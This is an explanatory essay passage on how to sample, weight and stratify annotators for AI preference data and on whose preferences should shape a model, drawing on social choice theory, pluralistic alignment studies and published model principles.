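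A stratum that makes up 20% of the population and 10% of the sample gets a weight of 2. The population shares can come from the Integrated Values Survey for any country it covers.

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested applying such weights in training by simply copying the labels of under-represented people. They imagined a population in which half the people readily call a tweet offensive and half do not. For each of 3,000 real tweets with many human judgements, they simulated six annotators of each type, then deleted three labels from the group that readily calls tweets offensive. This left six labels from one group and three from the other. The weights are 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75 for the larger group and 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5 for the smaller one. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so every label from the smaller group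 appears twice.

A classifier trained on the unbalanced labels predicted the share of people who would call a tweet offensive less accurately, and the error grew as the two groups disagreed more. Copying labels reduced the error to about the level of a balanced sample. The classifier's yes-or-no decisions hardly changed in either case, so counting only correct decisions would not have revealed the problem. Copying labels did not reliably help with hate speech, which annotators marked much less often, though it seemed to help on the tweets people disagreed about most.

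The simulation by Eckman and colleagues is good evidence that weighting can work when the designer knows which groups matter and has a fair number of people from each. They built both conditions into it. The result may not carry over to a chatbot tuned on preferences, because their classifier predicts how many people would object to a tweet, while a chatbot has to write one answer. Preference tuning can also exaggerate a majority view even when the data has the right proportions.

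Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, because a few people's quirks then count for more. If the weights are unrelated to people's answers, a rough formula is

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

For 900 people in the simulation's proportions, 600 with a weight of 1 and 300 with a weight of 2, this gives an effective sample size of 1,200² / 1,800, or 800, which is a small loss. But if a stratum makes up 10% of the population and only ten people in a sample of 1,000, each of the ten needs a weight of 10. The effective sample size drops to 550, and the designer still has only ten people's preferences for that stratum.

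A designer can also balance a sample by discarding people from over-represented groups, as in Community Alignment's balanced subset, but this wastes work already paid for.

Weights based only on demographics correct the mix of values only as far as age, sex and education predict values. Agarwal and colleagues chose those three because the combination explained much more of the variation in values than simpler ones, such as sex and age, without producing too many tiny strata. Adding the ten questions would help, but the weights still could not correct for reasons to volunteer that neither the questions nor the demographics capture, such as being comfortable with computers.

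### How much precision stratification buys

Stratified sampling makes an average more precise by removing one source of luck. In a simple random sample of n people, the variance of the average is the total variance divided by n:

variance (simple random) = (variance between strata + variance within strata) / n

Part of that comes from accidentally drawing too many people from one stratum and too few from another. Proportional allocation gives each stratum exactly its share of the places, so this can no longer happen and only the second part remains:

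variance (proportional) = variance within strata / n

Compared with simple random sampling, proportional stratification lowers the variance of an estimate by the variance between strata divided by the sample size n, as Zuev (2013) sets out in lecture notes on sampling. The variance of the estimate therefore falls by the share of variance that the strata explain, so strata that explain 10% reduce it by 10%.

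In an invented example, three strata contain 60%, 30% and 10% of a population, and 30%, 50% and 80% of their members prefer answer A to answer B. Overall support is 0.6 × 30 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 80, or 41%. For a choice between two answers, the variance is the share choosing A times the share choosing B, which is 0.41 × 0.59 = 0.2419 in total. The variance within strata is

0.6 × (0.3 × 0.7) + 0.3 × (0.5 × 0.5) + 0.1 × (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.217

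The strata explain the remaining 0.0249, or about 10%. With 1,000 people, stratifying lowers the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) from 1.56 to 1.47 percentage points, a modest gain given how strongly the strata disagree. Recruiting about 115 more people at random would lower it by the same amount.

Proportional allocation ignores the fact that opinion may be more divided in some strata than in others. In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman derived the allocation that makes the overall average as precise as possible:

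n_h = n · W_h · S_h / Σ W_k · S_k

Here n_h is the number of people to recruit from stratum h, n is the total number of people, W_h is the stratum's share of the population, and S_h is the standard deviation of answers within it. The denominator sums W·S over all strata so that the n_h add up to n. The formula gives more places to strata that are larger or whose members' answers vary more. When recruitment costs differ, the designer also divides each W·S by the square root of the cost per person, so a stratum whose members cost four times as much gets half as many places as another with the same W·S.

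In the example, the standard deviations are √0.21 = 0.458, √0.25 = 0.5 and √0.16 = 0.4. Multiplying them by the population shares gives 0.275, 0.15 and 0.04, which add to 0.465. The smallest stratum therefore gets 1,000 × 0.04 / 0.465, or 86 places. The table compares this with other ways of dividing the 1,000 places, assuming the designer weights the strata by their population shares when calculating the overall figure.

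| Allocation | People per stratum | Standard error, overall | Standard error, smallest stratum | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 600, 300, 100 | 1.47 points | 4.0 points | 1,115 |
| Neyman | 591, 323, 86 | 1.47 points | 4.3 points | 1,119 |
| Halfway between proportional and equal | 467, 316, 217 | 1.55 points | 2.7 points | 1,006 |
| Equal | 333, 333, 333 | 1.73 points | 2.2 points | 809 |

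Neyman allocation barely improves on proportional allocation because the standard deviation of a two-way choice only ranges from 0.4 to 0.5 when support lies between 20% and 80%. Tests of AI systems have also found moderate gains, though they stratified test questions and model answers instead of people. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) reports that, on the preference dataset HelpSteer3, quotas based on predicted variation cut the average squared error by 3% in one setting and 7% in another, compared with proportional quotas. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), an approximation to Neyman's rule reduced the error to 84% of an unstratified sample's, while proportional and equal allocation both reduced it to about 91%.

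The rule also requires knowing how much answers vary within each stratum before collecting any answers. *TS-Neyman* (2026) starts with a small pilot in each stratum, estimates the standard deviations, and adjusts the remaining recruitment as answers arrive.

Choosing an allocation is harder for a preference dataset because it contains thousands of prompts. If only 5% and 10% of the two larger strata choose A on another prompt, while the smallest stratum splits evenly, Neyman's formula gives the smallest stratum 185 places instead of 86, so no single allocation is best for both prompts. Proportional allocation is a sensible default for estimating averages because, ignoring minor rounding, it does at least as well as a simple random sample on every prompt.

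### One average or separate groups

Equal allocation cuts the smallest stratum's standard error from 4.0 to 2.2 points but raises the overall standard error from 1.47 to 1.73, so it makes little sense for a designer who wants one average. Elliott writes in *Introduction to Sampling and Weighting* that disproportionate sampling makes estimates for particular groups more precise and the overall estimate less precise. It is inefficient unless the designer needs estimates for those groups, sampling costs differ between strata, or opinion is known to vary more in some strata. The halfway allocation in the table is often a good compromise, because it is about as precise overall as a simple random sample and still reduces the smallest stratum's standard error by about a third.

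Forgetting the weights can do more damage than choosing the wrong allocation. With equal numbers from each group and no weights, support for answer A comes out at 53%, the plain average of 30, 50 and 80, although 59% of the population prefers B. Standard preference tuning does not use weights, so it would teach a model to favour the answer that most people rejected. A designer might deliberately give a small group extra influence, but it should not happen because someone left out the weights.

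The sample sizes in these calculations are numbers of people, not comparisons. The median Community Alignment annotator made 67 comparisons. If the correlation between one person's choices is only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 66 × 0.1, or 7.6, so those 67 choices carry as much information about the population as roughly nine choices by different people. Asking the same annotators for more comparisons may help a model learn their tastes in detail, but it adds much less information about the population than recruiting more people would.

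The best design depends on what the data is for. A company tuning one general model to average preferences would want people from many countries, in numbers proportional to the size of each stratum, and modest weights. A company building separate models for different groups, or checking which groups its model serves badly, needs enough people to study each stratum and would have more reason to pay for screening. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), developers' technical reports often explain such design choices only in part, or not at all. Unless a developer states the purpose, outsiders cannot judge whether 100 people from a small stratum were enough.

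## Should coverage of the map decide whose preferences count?

A designer who recruits devout Nigerians can learn what they want from an AI model, but whether the model should act on it is a separate question. Zhang and colleagues do not advocate deploying models tuned solely towards one end of an axis, and call learning diverse preferences an intermediate step. Agarwal and colleagues also leave the question open. They reproduce survey respondents' values unchanged and let others in the field decide what to do about the controversial ones.

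Somebody has to decide whose preferences shape a model's default answers, because the model needs a way to answer people who have said nothing about themselves. Although sampling people from across the map is a good way to find out what they want, it is poorly suited to deciding whose preferences should prevail when they disagree.

### Four answers

The simplest answer is to count everyone in the world equally. The economist John Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining a person who had to choose rules for society without knowing who they would be in it. If that person did not mind risk, they would give everyone's interests the same weight. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes this argument before criticising the approach. The main drawback of equal weighting is that a minority can be outvoted every time. If most annotators don't notice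 antisemitic tropes, for example, a model trained on their equally weighted preferences learns to overlook them too.

A second possibility is to count the preferences of the people a system affects, since they bear the consequences and often know more about them. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from this group and suggest that others could speak for small children and animals. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did, and models tuned on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than models tuned on men's.

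People disagree about who is affected by a model, and a company may be tempted to count only its users. But people whom a model serves badly tend to stop using it, so a sample of users would leave them out and the model would go on serving them badly. The sample would also miss affected people who never use the model, such as a job applicant whose letter an employer's model rejects.

Equal coverage of value positions means sampling the same number of people from each part of the map. Its advantage is that rare outlooks can't drop out of the data by chance. But as a rule for dividing influence, it gives equal weight to positions rather than to people. In the nine-cell grid described earlier, about 21% of people fall in the central cell and 7% in each corner, if the axes are unrelated. Equal numbers per cell would give someone in a corner nearly three times the influence of someone in the middle,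 and it is hard to see why an unusual combination of views should entitle a person to that.

The remaining answer is to look for principles that people could accept as fair, instead of adding up their preferences. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that even someone who had found the correct moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else of it, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on those who disagree. People can still agree on principles for a particular subject for different religious or philosophical reasons, which John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Gabriel also considers principles that people would choose without knowing their own beliefs or place in society, and principles they adopt through voting and discussion.

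Any real procedure needs participants, however, so someone still has to decide whom to include. Gabriel accepts that voting on principles risks this kind of regress. He also cites a 2019 review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found them converging on five principles, including fairness and privacy. Interpretations of the principles differed between documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were under-represented among the documents' sources. A list of principles can therefore have the same gaps as a preference dataset.

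### India and Iceland

India has about 1.45 billion people and Iceland about 390,000. If a designer allocated 3,000 places in a sample in proportion to world population, India would get about 530, and the chance of including even one Icelander would be one in seven. PLURAL instead includes 100 people from each of its countries. Under that rule, each Icelander in the sample would represent 3,900 people and each Indian 14.5 million.

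Giving every country the same number of places has some merit, because Iceland has its own language, laws and customs, and Icelanders can't count on Indian annotators to notice when an answer makes no sense there. But the rule depends heavily on where borders fall. If India's 28 states became separate countries, the same people would get 28 times as many places. Under coverage of the map, a designer who had already recruited Swedes might leave Iceland out altogether, because its values are close to those of the other Nordic countries.

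Gabriel asks whether a vote on AI principles should represent individuals or states, but doesn't settle the question. A designer can avoid part of the conflict between the two by recruiting equal numbers of people from each country and then weighting them by population. A hundred Icelanders are enough to reveal that a model serves Iceland badly. The weights stop them from outvoting India on an answer that everyone receives, but also leave them with almost no effect on a shared model. Fixing the problems they reveal would therefore take a deliberate decision, such as setting a separate default for Icelandic users.

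### Turning many preferences into one model

Even if everyone agreed on whom to include, the result would depend on how a developer combines those people's preferences. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 people who rank three options. Four rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Three well-known voting rules each produce a different winner from these rankings.

| Rule | What happens | Winner |
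|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Each first place earns 2 points and each second place 1, so C gets 25, B 24 and A 20 | C |
| Instant runoff | C has the fewest first places and drops out, then A beats B by 12 to 11 | A |
| Ranked pairs | Majorities prefer A to B (12–11), B to C (13–10) and C to A (15–8), so the rule ignores the narrowest majority | B |

No rule will remove the problem entirely. In the 1950s, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule that can combine every possible set of rankings of three or more options meets three modest conditions at once: it follows unanimous preferences, it ranks A against B using only people's views of A and B, and it does not simply copy one person's ranking.

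Developers who train a reward model have already picked a rule for combining people's preferences, often without realising it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that with unlimited data and complete freedom to score each answer, standard training ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. This favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. When devout and secular annotators disagree, a bland answer may therefore beat both groups' preferred answers.

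Near-copies of an answer can also change which answer wins a Borda count, and they are common because models tend to repeat themselves. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer a religious answer to a secular one, so the religious answer wins. If we then add a slightly clumsier version of the secular answer, which everyone ranks just below the original, the religious answer gets 2 points from each of 60 people, or 120. The original secular answer gets 1 point from each of those 60 and 2 from each of the other 40, or 140, and wins even though nobody's opinion has changed. A designer who balances the annotators but lets a model produce three secular answers for every religious one may still bias the outcome. Taking a majority vote on each pair before training would avoid the reversal here, but would also discard the fact that 40% disagreed.

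A developer doesn't have to reduce everyone's preferences to one answer. Ali and colleagues summarise a 2024 proposal by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, who distinguished three kinds of pluralistic model. The first presents several reasonable answers, the second adopts a particular perspective on request, and the third gives answers in the same proportions as a population would.

These aims call for different samples. Covering the map helps most with listing the reasonable answers, because a developer needs people from every position but their exact numbers hardly matter. A model that can adopt a perspective needs plenty of data from people who hold it. Matching a population requires accurate proportions, and this aim suits a simulated opinion poll much better than personal advice. If 40% of a population disapproved of homosexuality, a gay teenager who asked a model matched to that population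 for help would have a 40% chance of getting a disapproving answer.

### When the range includes a view that others find harmful

A sample that covers the survival end of the horizontal axis will include many people who answer 1 (never) when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable. Suppose a father writes that his son has just come out as gay, and asks what to say to him. One candidate response tells the father to accept his son fully, another suggests how to stay close to him while being honest about a religious objection, and a third recommends sending him to someone who will change his sexual orientation. An annotator who answered 1 might choose the second or the third, and we can't tell which from the survey answer alone.

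Agarwal and colleagues favour representing respondents' views faithfully, at least in the data. If a respondent said that bribery is justifiable or that men have more right to a job than women, their method generates replies that defend those positions. A researcher who quietly removed such views would be imposing their own, and users of the dataset couldn't see what was missing. That is a good reason to keep the views in a research dataset, but a much weaker reason to train an assistant on them, because the assistant's advice can harm people who were never asked for their views. Anyone who trains an assistant on the data without filtering it chooses by default to include these positions.

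Training on such data may also have less effect than expected. PLURAL hardly changed the tuned models' average match with national attitudes to gender equality. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier safety training may have limited the change, and ask whether a closer match would have represented those attitudes faithfully or reproduced harmful bias.

Gabriel supports using human rights to limit what AI may do, even where an oppressive practice has wide local support. African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought all contain justifications for human rights, so these limits need not belong to one culture. But he also notes that rights against violence, which have broad support, settle only a few cases, and that more demanding rights give more guidance but have less support. For example, dozens of countries still outlaw same-sex relationships, so a rule against helping anyone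 attack gay people would find wider agreement than a rule that models must treat gay and straight couples alike.

Supporters of the second rule can reply that rights exist to protect people from majorities, so those rights don't need everyone's approval. This is reasonable, but it rests on a moral argument, and a company that adopts it shouldn't imply that the whole world already agrees.

A third policy is to adapt the model to each society. This lets people live with principles they have endorsed and would spare a religious country advice written for a secular one. Gabriel sees three limits: some local practices are oppressive, societies with different principles still come into conflict, and a global technology may be hard to divide up by country. In the example, the son and his father live in the same society, and adapting the model to its average opinion would serve the son worst.

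A floor and adaptation together handle the case better than either alone. The model could help a devout father find religious words for a kind conversation, but refuse to help him lock the boy up or arrange a supposed cure. The floor applies to what the model does, so there is no need to exclude annotators who answered 1. Excluding them would also lose their views on grief, debt and raising children. Everything above the floor remains in dispute, including whether the model should tell the father his objection is mistaken.

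### Adapting without stereotyping

Adapting a model by country also risks stereotyping users, if the model treats them all as holding their country's typical views. Agarwal and colleagues warn of this, but also that ignoring national tendencies risks erasing real differences. The risk of stereotyping is serious because nationality usually explains only a minority of the differences between individuals' answers. For example, a Brazilian atheist who asks how to comfort a friend shouldn't be given a prayer just because most Brazilians are religious.

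Using map positions instead of countries doesn't remove this risk. "Traditional" is also a label, and a model could learn to assume that everyone who mentions a church opposes divorce. It is safer to adapt to what the user has said and to ask when it matters. If the father in the example mentions his faith, the model has a much better reason to use religious language than his location could provide.

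Some unplanned variation between languages already exists. Claude, for example, is warmer in Hindi than in English. Anthropic says its written principles don't specify how values should vary between languages. It doesn't yet know how much of the variation is desirable, and says finding out would mean weighing the views of the people who speak those languages. A sample of Hindi speakers with varied values would help, because one group of young graduates in Delhi could easily mistake its own taste for the norm.

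### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a model should meet standards that suit its role, and that people's preferences are only evidence about what those standards should be. They therefore think the debate over whose preferences count starts from the wrong question. They point out that annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, as a driving examiner judges whether someone drives safely, and rarely say what they want for themselves. Even if most people would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, that doesn't settle whether a model should write them.

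They also argue that preferences adapt to circumstances, including oppressive ones, an idea they take from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. This matters for the map because Inglehart and Welzel explain survival values partly by insecurity. An annotator may prefer cautious advice about keeping a job because losing it would be a disaster. If so, it would be wrong to treat that preference as a timeless part of the person's culture or to ignore it, since cautious advice may be right for someone with no savings.

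For a general assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest standards such as admitting uncertainty about what the user values, leaving hard choices to the user, and considering other people's interests. Everyone with a stake would negotiate these standards, and different systems could have different ones. If negotiations fail, developers could work out what people would probably have agreed to. Groups could also run separate systems where this does little harm to outsiders, and settle for minimum safety rules where it does more.

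This account better describes what annotators do, and it explains why a popular answer can still be unacceptable. It doesn't solve the problem of representation, because someone still has to choose the negotiators or decide what absent people would have agreed to. A developer who has consulted only Californians will probably guess badly. Preference data from across the map would make those guesses less parochial, even if it weren't binding.

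### Written principles and public input

Leading developers now combine annotators' choices with written principles. Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution* that it wants Claude to be genuinely helpful while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a few hard rules apply whatever a user asks, while users can change defaults such as tone. For instance, a user can get insulting jokes about themselves, but not help making a bomb.

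The structure resembles a set of fixed minimum rules with room to adapt beyond them, although OpenAI's own staff write and approve the text. Some of its rules would have different effects in different countries. For example, the hard rules cover behaviour that could violate the law, and some countries' laws forbid same-sex relationships.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also surveyed about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values matter. A model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a model turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the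 Model Spec, and OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the Model Spec than it sounds. Participants never read the document, and the model that applied it had already learned from human preferences, so its judgments might have matched theirs without the document. An average can also hide a group that disagrees much more often. OpenAI acknowledges several limits, including that everyone had to read English and that it never checked the final proposals with participants. Public input was also less likely to change the rules with the most authority. The survey was advisory and gave participants no vote.

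Annotators can supply criteria for a good answer as well as choose between answers. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same participants, published the criteria that people wrote or rated for 986 prompts. When a prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some criteria called for no moral or religious commentary, while others called for Islamic context or a discussion of harm to women. A ranking alone would not have revealed that conflict. The full dataset keeps such conflicts, but a shorter version keeps only the compatible criteria with the highest average ratings, up to four per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. For the Senegal prompt, it includes criteria on neutrality and mentioning gender equality, but none on Islamic context.

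Written principles leave much to annotators' judgement. Pourdavood points out in *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?* that particular groups of people write these documents, so the resulting models may reflect those groups' cultures. The principles can also conflict. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes tests in which twelve leading models had to trade off one value against another where their guidelines gave no clear answer, and the models often behaved differently from one another. Preferences collected in training can fill such gaps without anyone deciding that they should.

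Recruiting people from every part of the map is most useful for finding these gaps. A developer could show them all the same draft rule and sample answers, ask for reasons as well as rankings, and publish each group's results alongside the average. If devout participants in Egypt and Indonesia both objected to a default that Americans and Swedes liked, the developer would have to change the default or explain publicly why it was keeping it.
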